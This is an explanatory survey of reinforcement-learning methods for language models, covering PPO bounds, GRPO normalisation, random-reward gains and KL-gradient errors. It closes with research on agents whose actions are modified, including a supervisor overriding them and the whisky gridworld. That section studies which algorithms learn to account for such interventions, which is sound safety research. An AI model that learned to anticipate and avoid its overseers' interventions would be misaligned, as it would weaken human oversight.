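Here C is the number of batches, K is the number of steps per batch, η is the step size, Δ is the initial shortfall in return, and G is another constant. The first term shrinks as the learner takes more steps, while the second grows as it moves further on the same data. K and η appear only as a product, so ten steps of 0.001 give the same bound as one step of 0.01. Extra steps can compensate for a small step size without new data, but if the step size is already ideal, extra steps can slow training.

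With sampled data, two further errors remain no matter how many batches the learner collects. One is sampling noise, which larger batches reduce. The other comes from bias in the advantage estimates and is proportional to the square of the episode length. For a 1,000-step episode, the square is a million, so value errors as large as those in the 2018 experiments could make the bound useless.

The algorithm in the proof also differs slightly from PPO. It drops any sample whose ratio leaves the clipping range, whereas PPO keeps those whose gradient would bring the ratio back. It also keeps the outer discount, which PPO normally omits. A small gradient means only that the policy has stopped improving locally, which can happen at a poor policy. Döring and colleagues describe their constants as huge and present the result as an explanation of PPO's structure rather than a guide to its settings.

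While developing the proof, they found a side effect in how PPO estimates advantages. Generalised advantage estimation, like TD(λ), multiplies the weight of each n-step estimate by λ for every extra step. Near the end of an episode, longer estimates do not exist, and standard code gives their weight to the longest one available. With λ = 0.95 and five steps left, the weights are 5%, 4.8%, 4.5%, 4.3% and 81%, so the result depends mostly on the noisiest of the five estimates.

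Döring and colleagues instead rescale the weights to add up to 1 while keeping their proportions. In the example, the weights become 22%, 21%, 20%, 19% and 18%. On Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task in which the last few actions matter most, PPO learned substantially faster with this change. The comparison averaged 20 runs and used the default settings of a popular code library. Rescaling the weights only at the fixed limit of 1,000 steps, and not when an episode ended earlier, did about as well as standard PPO.

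The standard weights make mathematical sense when an episode has really ended. Every longer estimate would then equal the longest available one, so it is natural to give that estimate their combined weight. Rescaling reduces noise but relies more on the value network, so a poor one could cancel the benefit. Apart from their Lunar Lander results, Döring and colleagues report only a small test on the Ant robot, where rescaling also did well.

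### From whole responses to single tokens

A language model chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and training often gives one reward for the complete response. The exact ratio for a response is the product of the ratios of all its tokens. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, show how the usual token-level objective approximates this product. They write each token's ratio as 1 + δ and drop every term that multiplies two or more of the δs:

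(1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂)…(1 + δ_T) ≈ 1 + δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_T

The gradient of the right-hand side needs only one ratio per token. For two tokens with ratios of 1.1, the exact product is 1.21 and the approximation is 1.2. But in long responses, the approximation can be far off even when each ratio is close to 1. If all 1,000 tokens have a ratio of 1.001, the product is 2.72 and the approximation is 2. With ratios of 1.01, the product is about 21,000 and the approximation is 11. These are extreme cases, because real ratios lie on both sides of 1 and partly cancel. Still, few algorithms use the exact product, because a handful of responses with very large products could dominate the update.

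Qi and colleagues derived an exact formula for the error of the token-level objective. For each token, the formula multiplies the change in that token's ratio by the combined change in the ratios of all later tokens. The error is therefore zero if the update changes the model's choice at only one position, and it grows as changes at different positions combine.

### When identical parameters give different probabilities

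The approximation requires the trained policy to stay close to the rollout policy. In language-model training, the two differ even before the first update because separate programs generate the responses and compute the gradients. The program that generates responses is built for speed and may store numbers with less precision or add them in a different order, which changes how they round. The two programs can therefore assign different probabilities to the same token even with the same parameters.

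Zheng and colleagues split each token's ratio into two factors:

ratio = (software mismatch) × (policy staleness)

The mismatch factor compares the two programs at the old parameters, and the staleness factor compares the new parameters with the old ones inside the training software. If the factors are 1.05 and 1.1, the full ratio is their product, 1.155. Staleness arises when a learner splits a large batch into several updates, or when it continues training while older versions of the model are still generating responses.

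The mismatch between the probabilities computed by the sampling and training software can be much larger in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. A tiny rounding difference can change which experts the model selects. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu et al., 2025) gives an example in which the sampling software assigns a token a probability of 0.9 and the training software assigns it 0.001.

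PPO's clipping doesn't protect against some of these errors. If the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.001 and the training software gives it 0.9, the ratio is 900. When the advantage is negative, PPO keeps the full gradient (the bottom right of the clipping table), so one rounding error can have a very large effect on the update.

#### Collapse without a correction

Zheng and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters on 4,096 mathematics problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They deliberately made the mismatch large by using 8-bit numbers for sampling and 16-bit numbers for training.

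The first set of runs used each batch of 1,024 responses for only one update. The data were never stale, so the ratio corrected only the software mismatch. Plain policy gradient with this correction was the most stable method and scored highest on 90 competition problems. Without the correction, training soon collapsed and the model's choices rapidly became less random. Dividing each response's objective by its length kept training stable but lowered the scores.

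Leaving out the ratio can push the policy towards a token just because the sampler chooses it more often. Suppose the training software gives two tokens equal probabilities, but the sampler chooses the first one 60% of the time. Both tokens lead to responses with an advantage of +0.5, so neither should become more likely. Without the ratio, the average update to the first token's logit is 0.5 × (0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.05, which makes that token more likely. With the ratio, the average update is zero.

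In later runs, Zheng and colleagues used larger batches and split each one into two, four or eight updates, which added staleness. These runs needed both clipping and Routing Replay, which records the model's choice of experts and reuses it during training. With two or four updates per batch, leaving out either one led to early collapse.

Replaying the training software's own routes worked better with two updates per batch, but replaying the sampler's routes worked better with four or eight. With the most stale data, replaying the training software's routes could not keep training stable. Both kinds of replay change the policy that the learner is optimising, because the model would normally choose new experts as its parameters change. This may explain why replaying the sampler's routes brought no benefit with one update per batch, even though it reduced the mismatch.

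Once training was stable, runs with and without stale data reached similar peak scores. The results come from one large model and an unusually severe mismatch, but the comparison with fresh data is strong evidence that software differences alone can cause a collapse.

#### What clipping should measure

Qi and colleagues argue that the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one is a poor measure of how far a policy has moved. If an update lowers a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.808, which is inside PPO's usual range, although the probability has fallen by 19 percentage points. If an update raises a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100, although the probability has risen by only about 1 percentage point. Clipping therefore restricts rare tokens heavily but allows large changes to common ones.

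Their method, DPPO, keeps the direction of PPO's rule but stops an update when an estimate of the total change in the token probabilities is too large. The simplest estimate is the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. On models with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster and more stably than GRPO, a PPO variant without a value network. With the 30-billion-parameter base model, it beat GRPO even when only GRPO used Routing Replay.

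One experiment tested which updates cause collapse by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 problems that it could already solve at least some of the time. A stable method should eventually solve all of them. Methods that used ratios without limiting how far the policy could change collapsed, even at a very low learning rate. To prevent this, it was enough to block updates that lowered the probability of a token in a bad response when that probability was already at least 0.5 below its value at sampling. These made up at most 0.5% of updates. A limit of 0.8 instead of 0.5 was too loose to prevent collapse.

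These experiments conflict with those of Zheng and colleagues on two points. The Qwen team decided when to clip by comparing the new policy with probabilities recomputed in the training software, and it capped very large mismatch ratios at 5. When Qi and colleagues tested these choices, clipping against recomputed probabilities led to collapse, and capping the ratios made it happen sooner. Measuring the change from the sampler's own probabilities prevented the collapse and avoided recomputing them, which saved about a quarter of the total computation. The two groups used different models, precisions and safeguards, so their results don't show which rule is better in general.

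### Error bounds and response length

The penalty of 2T(T − 1)ξD² in the TRPO-style bound grows with the square of the response length T. One factor of T comes from adding up errors over all the tokens. The other arises because each token can change the context for later tokens, so the context may drift further from the data at every step.

Li and colleagues derived bounds that grow more slowly. When KL divergence is used to limit the drift, the limit grows with the square root of the number of earlier tokens, and the total is proportional to T^1.5. If the KL divergence of the whole response stays small, the limit on the drift is fixed and the total is proportional to T. The table applies their formulas to rewards between 0 and 1, with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 for any token and 0.01 for the whole response.

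| Response length | Bound growing with T² | With T^1.5 | With T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 tokens | 100 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| 4,096 tokens | 1,677 | 35 | 8.2 |

With an additional assumption about total variation, the last figure falls to 4.1, about 400 times lower than the classical bound. The reward cannot improve by more than 1, so an error bound of 4.1 still cannot guarantee any improvement at that length, although Li and colleagues describe their guarantee as the first useful one for long responses. The new bounds become informative only when responses are shorter or the policies differ even less.

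All the bounds depend on the largest divergence at any token. Limiting the average divergence cannot control this maximum, because a large divergence in one rare context hardly affects the average. Ignoring the gradient of a token with high divergence does not help either, since the two policies still differ there. Trust Region Masking therefore discards a whole response if the KL divergence at any of its tokens exceeds a threshold.

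Li and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, and measured its accuracy on the 30 problems of a 2025 mathematics competition. Training was less stable with ordinary clipping than with unclipped token ratios. Masking kept training stable when the threshold was 0.05 for the worst token or 0.001 for the average over the response. When doubled, neither threshold kept training stable on its own, but the two together did.

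The guarantee does not explain this success. It holds only if every context the model could reach meets the threshold, and in that case masking would remove nothing. The worst-token threshold in the experiment was also 500 times the value in the table. Li and colleagues acknowledge the first problem and describe masking more modestly, as a way to remove the most destructive updates and to gauge, from the share of responses rejected, how much the two policies differ.

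Masking is also biased against long responses. If each token has a 0.01% chance of exceeding the threshold, the learner will discard about 10% of 1,000-token responses and 63% of 10,000-token responses. The model then learns less from its longest chains of reasoning. Li and colleagues propose variants that adjust for length.

### Improving the policy that people will use

The methods so far try to make the update in the training software more reliable. But users receive responses from the sampling software, and an improvement in the training software may not carry over to it. *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) divides the change in the sampler's performance into three parts: the gap between the two programs before the update, the improvement in the training software, and the gap after the update.

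Suppose a model solves 60% of problems when run in the sampler and 61% when run in the training software. An update raises the training software figure to 63%, but with the new parameters the model solves only 59% in the sampler. The change in the sampler figure is the sum of the initial gap between the two systems (+1 percentage point), the gain in the training software (+2) and the gap after the update (−4). The update therefore improved the model in the training software but made the usable model, the one in the sampler, 1 point worse.

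Liang and colleagues propose a method that first makes an update with a capped correction for the mismatch between the training software and the sampler. It then loads the new parameters into the sampler, generates answers to a set of validation problems, and compares the probabilities that the two programs give those answers. If the training software clearly favours the good answers more than the sampler does, the method treats the improvement as unreliable and restores the previous parameters.

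They trained two Qwen3 models with 8-bit sampling and averaged the scores over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | 4 billion parameters | 1.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.42 | 50.86 |
| GRPO with a falling learning rate | 65.66 | 52.23 |
| Correction and rollback | 66.71 | 53.97 |

Only the last method stayed stable until the end of training. The other two reached good scores and then deteriorated, so the difference is larger than the table shows for anyone who keeps training past the peak. The last method's advantage over a falling learning rate is only one to two points.

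Liang and colleagues tested each step separately on the larger model. The correction alone scored 65.36. Rollback alone prevented collapse but scored 62.81, less than GRPO, because rejecting bad updates does not produce better ones. They also tested whether rollback helped only because it applied fewer updates. In one comparison, rejecting 67% of updates at random did not prevent collapse, while rejecting 54% based on the measured gap did. The measured gap is therefore informative, although it is only a rough estimate of the true gap and does not formally guarantee that the sampler will improve.

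## Group-normalised policy gradients in language-model training

Many of the language-model methods above build on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024 as a variant of PPO without a value network. GRPO compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt and rescales the result in two ways. This rescaling changes what the update maximises, even when the rewards are correct and the samples are fresh.

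### One group of eight answers

GRPO is mostly used on problems whose answers a program, called a verifier, can check. For each prompt, it proceeds as follows:

1. The model generates G answers, and the verifier gives each a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
2. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward.
3. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Every token in an answer receives this number as its advantage.
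4. It multiplies the advantage by each token's probability ratio, with PPO's clipping, and averages over the tokens in each answer and then over the G answers.

Many versions also subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before training.

Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

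Including the sampled answer's own reward in the group mean is harmless, even though a baseline should not depend on that answer. The average reward of the other seven answers is a valid baseline, and subtracting the group mean instead gives exactly 7/8 of the result. A slightly higher learning rate makes up the difference. For a correct answer in this group, the other seven average 1/7, and 7/8 × (1 − 1/7) = 0.75. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove the corresponding result for any group size in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*.

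Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. Leaving answer length aside, Bay and Yearick show that the update for a prompt equals

σ × (average score of the correct answers − average score of the wrong answers)

where σ is the group's standard deviation and an answer's score is the gradient of its log-probability. Without the division, the multiplier would be σ². The table gives both for groups of eight.

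| Correct answers | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Multiplier with division | Multiplier without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

An evenly split group of eight has 1.5 times the multiplier of a group with one correct answer if the algorithm divides by σ, and 2.3 times if it does not. A group whose answers are all right or all wrong contributes nothing either way. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be of this kind on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, replaces such groups with newly sampled ones. Each batch then contains more groups that contribute, but the relative weight of easy and hard problems stays the same.

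The share of groups that produce an update can depend heavily on the prompt. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, tested OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, on school mathematics problems. With no examples in the prompt, 0.08% of its answers were correct, so about 99.4% of groups of eight would have been entirely wrong and produced no update. Adding three worked examples raised its accuracy to 18.3%, at which 80% of groups would produce an update.

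### How answer length changes the update

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that GRPO's two divisions bias training. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO, removes both.

Averaging over the tokens in each answer divides each token's weight by the answer's length. In the example group, each token has a weight of −0.0058 in a 100-token wrong answer and −0.00058 in a 1,000-token wrong answer. Long wrong answers therefore lose probability more slowly than short ones. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones, because their tokens get larger positive weights.

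If length had nothing to do with correctness, these effects would cancel. Long answers would lose less when they were wrong but also gain less when they were right. When the two are related, the division can reverse the direction of learning. Suppose a model chooses equally often between two approaches to a problem:

| | Approach X | Approach Y |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct answer | 50% | 60% |
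| Length when correct | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
| Length when wrong | 1,000 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Average advantage, not divided by length | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Average advantage, divided by length | +0.0020 | −0.0019 |

The last two rows leave out the division by the standard deviation, which would not change any signs. Without the division by length, the model learns to choose Y, which is right more often. Dividing by length makes it learn to choose X instead, because X's correct answers and Y's wrong answers are short and so dominate the averages.

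In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) consider the effect small in ordinary GRPO, where correct and wrong answers contribute about equally to the gradient. They argue that it is larger in GSPO, a variant that computes and clips one ratio for the whole answer. With the usual settings, GSPO clips more wrong answers than correct ones, so the wrong answers do less to offset the preference for short correct answers. When they trained the same vision-language model with each method, its responses grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO.

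To correct this, Liu and colleagues multiply each answer's loss by its length. Compared with GSPO, this raised accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition by up to 2.9 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.9 points for a 30-billion-parameter one. The competition has 30 problems, so the larger gain is about two problems. The training data also affected length: when the researchers added a set of harder mathematics problems, responses grew longer even under uncorrected GSPO.

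### Why equal gains count differently

If p is the chance of answering a problem correctly, the average policy gradient for that problem is ∇p. The standard deviation of a reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise is √(p(1 − p)). With large groups, GRPO's average update is therefore

∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p)

The equality holds because the derivative of 2 arcsin √p with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). Bay and Yearick credit this result to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. So GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p over problems, whereas Dr. GRPO maximises the average success rate.

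A small gain in p has a weight of about 10 at p = 0.01 and 2 at p = 0.5, so it counts about five times as much on the harder problem. The weight is also about 10 at p = 0.99. GRPO therefore gives more weight to very hard and very easy problems than to those in between.

Both objectives are highest when the model solves every problem, so they conflict only if improving on one problem makes the model worse at another. Suppose an update raises one success rate from 1% to 2% and lowers another from 50% to 46%. The average success rate falls by 1.5 percentage points. But 2 arcsin √p rises by 0.083 for the first problem and falls by 0.080 for the second, so GRPO's objective increases.

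The fivefold difference applies to very large groups. In Bay and Yearick's exact formula for finite groups, a gain at p = 0.01 counts only 1.4 times as much as one at p = 0.5 when the group has eight answers, and 3.4 times as much when it has 64. At p = 0.01, about 92% of groups of eight contain no correct answer, and a lone correct answer has an advantage of only 2.65. The arcsine objective therefore overstates the difficulty bias at common group sizes.

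### Whether the division helps training

Dividing by the standard deviation can also speed up learning. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts, each with its own parameter, so improving on one prompt could not reduce success on another. They found that GRPO raised success on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled. The two methods differed only in how fast they learned each prompt.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains dividing by the standard deviation as a way to adapt the step size to each problem. If a model almost always or almost never solves a problem, its success rate and the gradient change slowly with the parameters, so a large step is relatively safe. When the model solves the problem about half the time, the gradient can change faster, so a smaller step is safer.

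GRPO has a better proven convergence bound than the same method without division by the reward standard deviation, provided that this standard deviation averages below 0.4 during training. A problem's standard deviation is below 0.4 when its success rate is below 20% or above 80%. The proof assumes exact gradients, one correct answer per problem and a simplified policy. It also assumes that learning one problem does not affect any other, which rules out the conflicts between problems where the two objectives disagree. In a real training run, the gradients for different problems were nearly independent at first but became more closely related over time.

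Ge and colleagues also propose a version that does not need the last assumption. It selects problems in proportion to their standard deviation and divides each update by that standard deviation. The two factors cancel on average, so this version follows the gradient of the ordinary success rate while keeping the adaptive steps.

In their experiments, dividing by each problem's standard deviation helped in some conditions. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, it made no difference for the first 100 steps. By step 300, it had raised training accuracy by about 3 points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones, compared with no division. The gap later narrowed. A 7-billion-parameter model also did better with the division when it trained on harder problems. When it could already solve most of its training problems, the difference was no larger than the variation between runs.

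Two smaller comparisons found little difference between GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Hou trained OLMo-2 1B for 80 steps, and two Dr. GRPO runs finished 0.3 and 1.8 percentage points ahead of a single standard GRPO run. Runs of the same method differed by up to 1.8 points. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model and averaged its scores on eight mathematics benchmarks. The average was 34.24 with GRPO and 34.23 with Dr. GRPO, but the untrained model had already scored 33.02, so there was little improvement for the methods to differ on. The methods differed more on individual benchmarks, with GRPO 3.6 points ahead on one multiple-choice test and 3.1 behind on another.

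Wang and colleagues raise another objection to the division. If only one answer in a group of 16 is correct, its advantage is 3.87, even if the model guessed. Random guessing on a question with four options would produce four correct answers in 16 on average, so a single success is little evidence of good reasoning. Their alternative gives every correct answer the same advantage and scales the penalty for wrong answers to balance it. It scored 36.61 on the eight benchmarks, and its gains over GRPO were mostly on tests with few possible answers. DAPO also improved on GRPO, scoring 36.27, even though it keeps the division.

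### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues reported that GRPO could improve a model even when the rewards contained no information. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy by 29.1 percentage points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4.

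The policy gradient alone does not predict this. If a coin toss decides each reward, an answer's advantage is equally likely to be positive or negative regardless of its content, so the average update on fresh samples is zero. Researchers have proposed three explanations, based on clipping, memorised test problems and the strength of the model.

#### Clipping

Shao and colleagues suggested that PPO's clipping rule favours tokens that are already likely. When a token's probability ratio is outside the clipping range, only updates that would move it back towards the range have a gradient. Random rewards therefore lower the token's probability when the ratio is above the upper limit and raise it when the ratio is below the lower limit.

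The usual clipping limits are 0.8 and 1.2 times a token's old probability. A token that starts at 0.02 can easily pass both. A token that starts at 0.85 can fall below the lower limit of 0.68, but it cannot pass the upper limit because that would require a probability of 1.02. Clipping can therefore raise this token's probability but never lower it. Over many updates, this could strengthen the model's existing habits, such as working through problems in code.

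Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with and without clipping. The model's choices became less random with clipping and more random without it, as one would expect if clipping favours likely tokens. But accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it, so clipping cannot be necessary for the gains.

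They also found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens and calculated that the rest of the training signal was at least 17 times larger than clipping's contribution. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Under random rewards, the larger part averages to zero, so its cumulative effect grows only with the square root of the number of updates. A consistent bias 17 times smaller could match it after about 300 updates.

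#### Memorised test problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that Qwen had seen the test problems during its original training. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. The model reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size, were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, neither model completed any problem exactly.

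The researchers then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance on these problems, while random rewards gave no reliable improvement and reversed rewards quickly made it worse.

This test changed the type of problem as well as whether the model had seen it. Long calculations with random numbers may offer fewer useful habits for random rewards to strengthen than competition problems do. Wu and colleagues' own explanation also relies partly on clipping, working together with memorisation. They argue that memorised answers consist of high-probability tokens, which clipping favours, whereas the tokens in the 10-step calculations typically had probabilities near 0.5.

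#### Model strength

Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards help models that are already strong on the training problems. They trained a version of Llama that had learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. Without clipping, its score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but training collapsed at around step 150. The model also improved with clipping. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-Math model did not make similar gains, although it may have seen the test problems too.

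When trained on harder problems, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-Math model showed little meaningful improvement, while the Llama model and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model improved early in training. These results suggest that memorisation is not enough to produce the gains. It may still be necessary, because Chen and colleagues report signs of contamination on MATH-500 in both the original Llama and its teacher model.

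Their theory does not explain the improvement either. It measures how much of the correct answers' advantage is lost when the rewards are random. If 12 of 16 answers are correct, accurate rewards give the correct answers a combined advantage of 3 before dividing by the standard deviation. Random rewards lose all 3 on average, and the whole advantage is likewise lost for any other number of correct answers. The theory does predict smaller fluctuations when most answers are correct, which could explain why strong models train more smoothly.

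#### What the scores measure

Some of the gain may come from how researchers tested the models. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models scored much lower when the prompt used the official chat format, which they had not been trained on. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent improvement from reinforcement learning only restored the score it could already reach without that format. Oertell and colleagues (2025) also attributed the reported gains to details of the algorithms and tests. In their experiments, random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

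A study by Lv and colleagues, summarised in Gupta and Joshi (2026), *Checking the Checkers*, shows how learning changes as rewards become less informative. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, with PPO and reversed all the rewards for some of the questions. The model reached 75.85% on MATH-500 with correct rewards and 72.02% when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed. The correct rewards on the other 60% outweighed the reversed ones, so the average update still made correct answers more likely. At 50%, the correct and reversed rewards cancelled out, and the model did not learn.

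None of the three explanations accounts for all the results. The gains without clipping are strong evidence against clipping as the main cause, and the smaller Qwen model's failure shows that having seen the test problems is not enough to produce gains. Contamination and prompt format still make MATH-500 a poor test of whether random rewards improve Qwen's reasoning. Stronger evidence would require the same gains on new problems, with the starting score measured in the model's best prompt format.

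### When the KL estimate is right but its gradient is wrong

Chen and colleagues trained without a penalty for moving away from the reference model. When researchers do include one, it is usually based on the KL divergence,

KL = E[log π − log π_ref]

where the average is over samples from the current policy π, and π_ref is the reference model. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a Few Pitfalls in KL Divergence Gradient Estimation for RL*, showed that several published implementations estimate this quantity correctly but follow the wrong gradient.

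The parameters affect the KL divergence in two ways. They determine which tokens the model samples, and they determine the value of log π for each sampled token. By the product rule, the gradient has two terms:

∇KL = E[(log π − log π_ref) ∇log π] + E[∇log π]

The second term is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1, so the first term is the whole gradient. But if a program computes log π − log π_ref from sampled tokens and differentiates it as a loss, it treats the samples as fixed and gets only the second term. The penalty then has no effect on average and only adds noise.

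Three estimators are common. With x = π_ref/π for the sampled token, they are

k₁ = −log x, k₂ = ½(log x)², k₃ = x − 1 − log x

The average of x is 1, so k₁ and k₃ both have the correct average. The original GRPO uses k₃, which is never negative and usually varies less than k₁. k₂ has the wrong average, but when it is used as a loss, its gradient is (log π − log π_ref)∇log π, which is correct on average.

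Suppose the reference model gives two tokens equal probabilities and the current policy chooses the first one 90% of the time. The table shows each estimator's average value and its average gradient with respect to the first token's logit. The gradient should be positive, because minimising the penalty should make the first token less likely.

| Quantity | Average value | Gradient when differentiated as a loss | Gradient when subtracted from the reward |
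|---|---|---|---|
| True KL divergence | 0.368 | 0.198 | 0.198 |
| k₁ | 0.368 | 0 | 0.198 |
| k₂ | 0.285 | 0.198 | −0.101 |
| k₃ | 0.368 | 0.400 | −0.202 |

The last column applies when the program subtracts the estimate from the reward and then uses the ordinary policy gradient. This multiplies the estimate by ∇log π, which gives the correct gradient for k₁. But for k₂ and k₃, it leaves out the effect of the parameters on the estimate. In this example the resulting gradient has the wrong sign, so the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference model.

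When k₃ is used as a loss, its gradient is that of a different divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), in which the samples come from the reference model. The two gradients are nearly equal when the policies are close, but they differ more as training continues. In the table, k₃'s gradient is twice as large as it should be, but it can also be too small. If the reference model gives the first token a probability of 0.001 and the current policy gives it 0.5, the correct gradient is 1.73 and k₃'s is 0.50. The penalty is then weakest, relative to its intended strength, where the policy has learned to produce outputs that the reference model would almost never produce.

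Even k₂ gives only part of the gradient when the program applies it separately to each token in a multi-token answer. An early token affects the later text and therefore the later penalties, as it does with the ratio surrogate. To include this effect, the program can subtract k₁ from the reward at each token and count all later penalties in the return. It can also square the sum of the log-ratios over the whole answer, but this makes the estimate noisier.

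Tang and Munos demonstrated these errors in small tabular problems and in language-model training. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compared methods of applying the penalty while training several language models. With fresh data, methods with biased gradients could make training unstable, while methods with unbiased gradients produced better results both on tasks like the training problems and on different ones.

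The practical effect also depends on the penalty's strength. Wang and colleagues multiplied theirs by 0.001, which would make the error from using k₃ as a loss in the example about 0.0002. If the first token always led to a correct answer and the second to a wrong one, the gradient of the success rate would be 0.09, about 450 times larger. A wrong KL gradient therefore matters more when the penalty is stronger, or when the rewards within most groups are identical and the penalty provides much of the update.

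## How the choice of algorithm changes the behaviour that is learned

Two algorithms can receive the same reward, converge as their designers intended, and still learn different behaviour. This happens when their training targets are based on different assumptions about what the agent will do next.

### Walking along a cliff

Sutton and Barto illustrate this with a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and must reach the bottom right, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each step. If it steps into the cliff, it loses 100 points and returns to the start. The shortest route takes 13 steps and runs along the edge of the cliff.

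During training the agent explores with an ε-greedy policy. It takes the action with the highest estimated value 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the four directions at random. On each step along the edge, it therefore has a 2.5% chance of stepping off.

The Q-learning target uses the highest value in the next state, so it assumes that the agent will never slip. Sarsa, which dates from 1994, instead uses the action a′ that the agent actually takes next:

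r + γQ(s′, a′)

Because the next action, a′, is occasionally a step off the cliff, Sarsa's values include the expected penalty for falling. This is about 2.5 points for each of the ten edge cells, or 25 per crossing, while a detour along the top row adds only four steps. Sarsa therefore learns a longer path away from the cliff, while Q-learning learns the path along the edge.

In Sutton and Barto's experiment, the return per episode settled at roughly −50 for Q-learning and −25 for Sarsa. Q-learning earned less because it follows the edge path, where an agent with 10% exploration falls about once every three episodes. With exploration switched off, Q-learning does better, because the edge path earns −13 and Sarsa's path along the top row earns −17.

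Q-learning correctly estimates the value of acting perfectly from the next step on, and Sarsa correctly estimates the value of the exploring policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that Sarsa also converges to the optimal values if exploration fades to zero slowly enough for the agent to keep trying every action; otherwise the difference persists. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) reports the same two paths in a separate simulation with 30% exploration.

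### When the executed action is not the chosen one

In the cliff task, the agent's own exploration causes the slips. But a supervisor might override an agent's actions, or a damaged motor might fail to carry them out. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies which algorithms learn to account for such changes.

One of their tests is a small grid in which a bottle of whisky lies on the direct path to the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards a random move replaces the agent's chosen move 90% of the time. These random moves mostly lead away from the goal. Langlois and Everitt compared four methods:

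- **Q-learning** bootstraps from the highest value in the next state.
- **Sarsa** bootstraps from the next action that the agent actually executes.
- **Virtual Sarsa** bootstraps from an action sampled from the agent's policy, before any modification.
- **Evolutionary search** has no bootstrapped target. It tries out whole policies and favours those with higher total returns.

The first three update the value of the action that was executed, even if the agent chose a different one. A one-step version of the task shows why this matters. The whisky is worth 5 and the gold 50, and the agent gets a single move after drinking. If it chooses to go forward, it moves forward 19% of the time, 10% because its choice stands and 9% because the random move that replaces it happens to be forward. Any other move ends the episode without the gold.

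The learner updates the value of "forward" only when the agent really moves forward, so this value is 50. Nothing in it reflects how often the move fails. The failures can enter the value of drinking only through the next action in the target:

| Method | What follows the drink | Value of drinking | Value of avoiding the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Best action, worth 50 | 55 | 50 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Chosen action, worth 50 | 55 | 50 |
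| Sarsa | Executed action, worth 9.5 on average | 14.5 | 50 |
| Evolutionary search | Observed return, 9.5 on average | 14.5 | 50 |

The table assumes that exploration has faded. The full experiment gave the same pattern. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learned to drink the whisky, and Sarsa and evolutionary search learned to avoid it.

Leike and colleagues, who designed the original version of this test in 2017, suggested that the difference was between on-policy and off-policy learning. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it learns about its current policy and still drinks.

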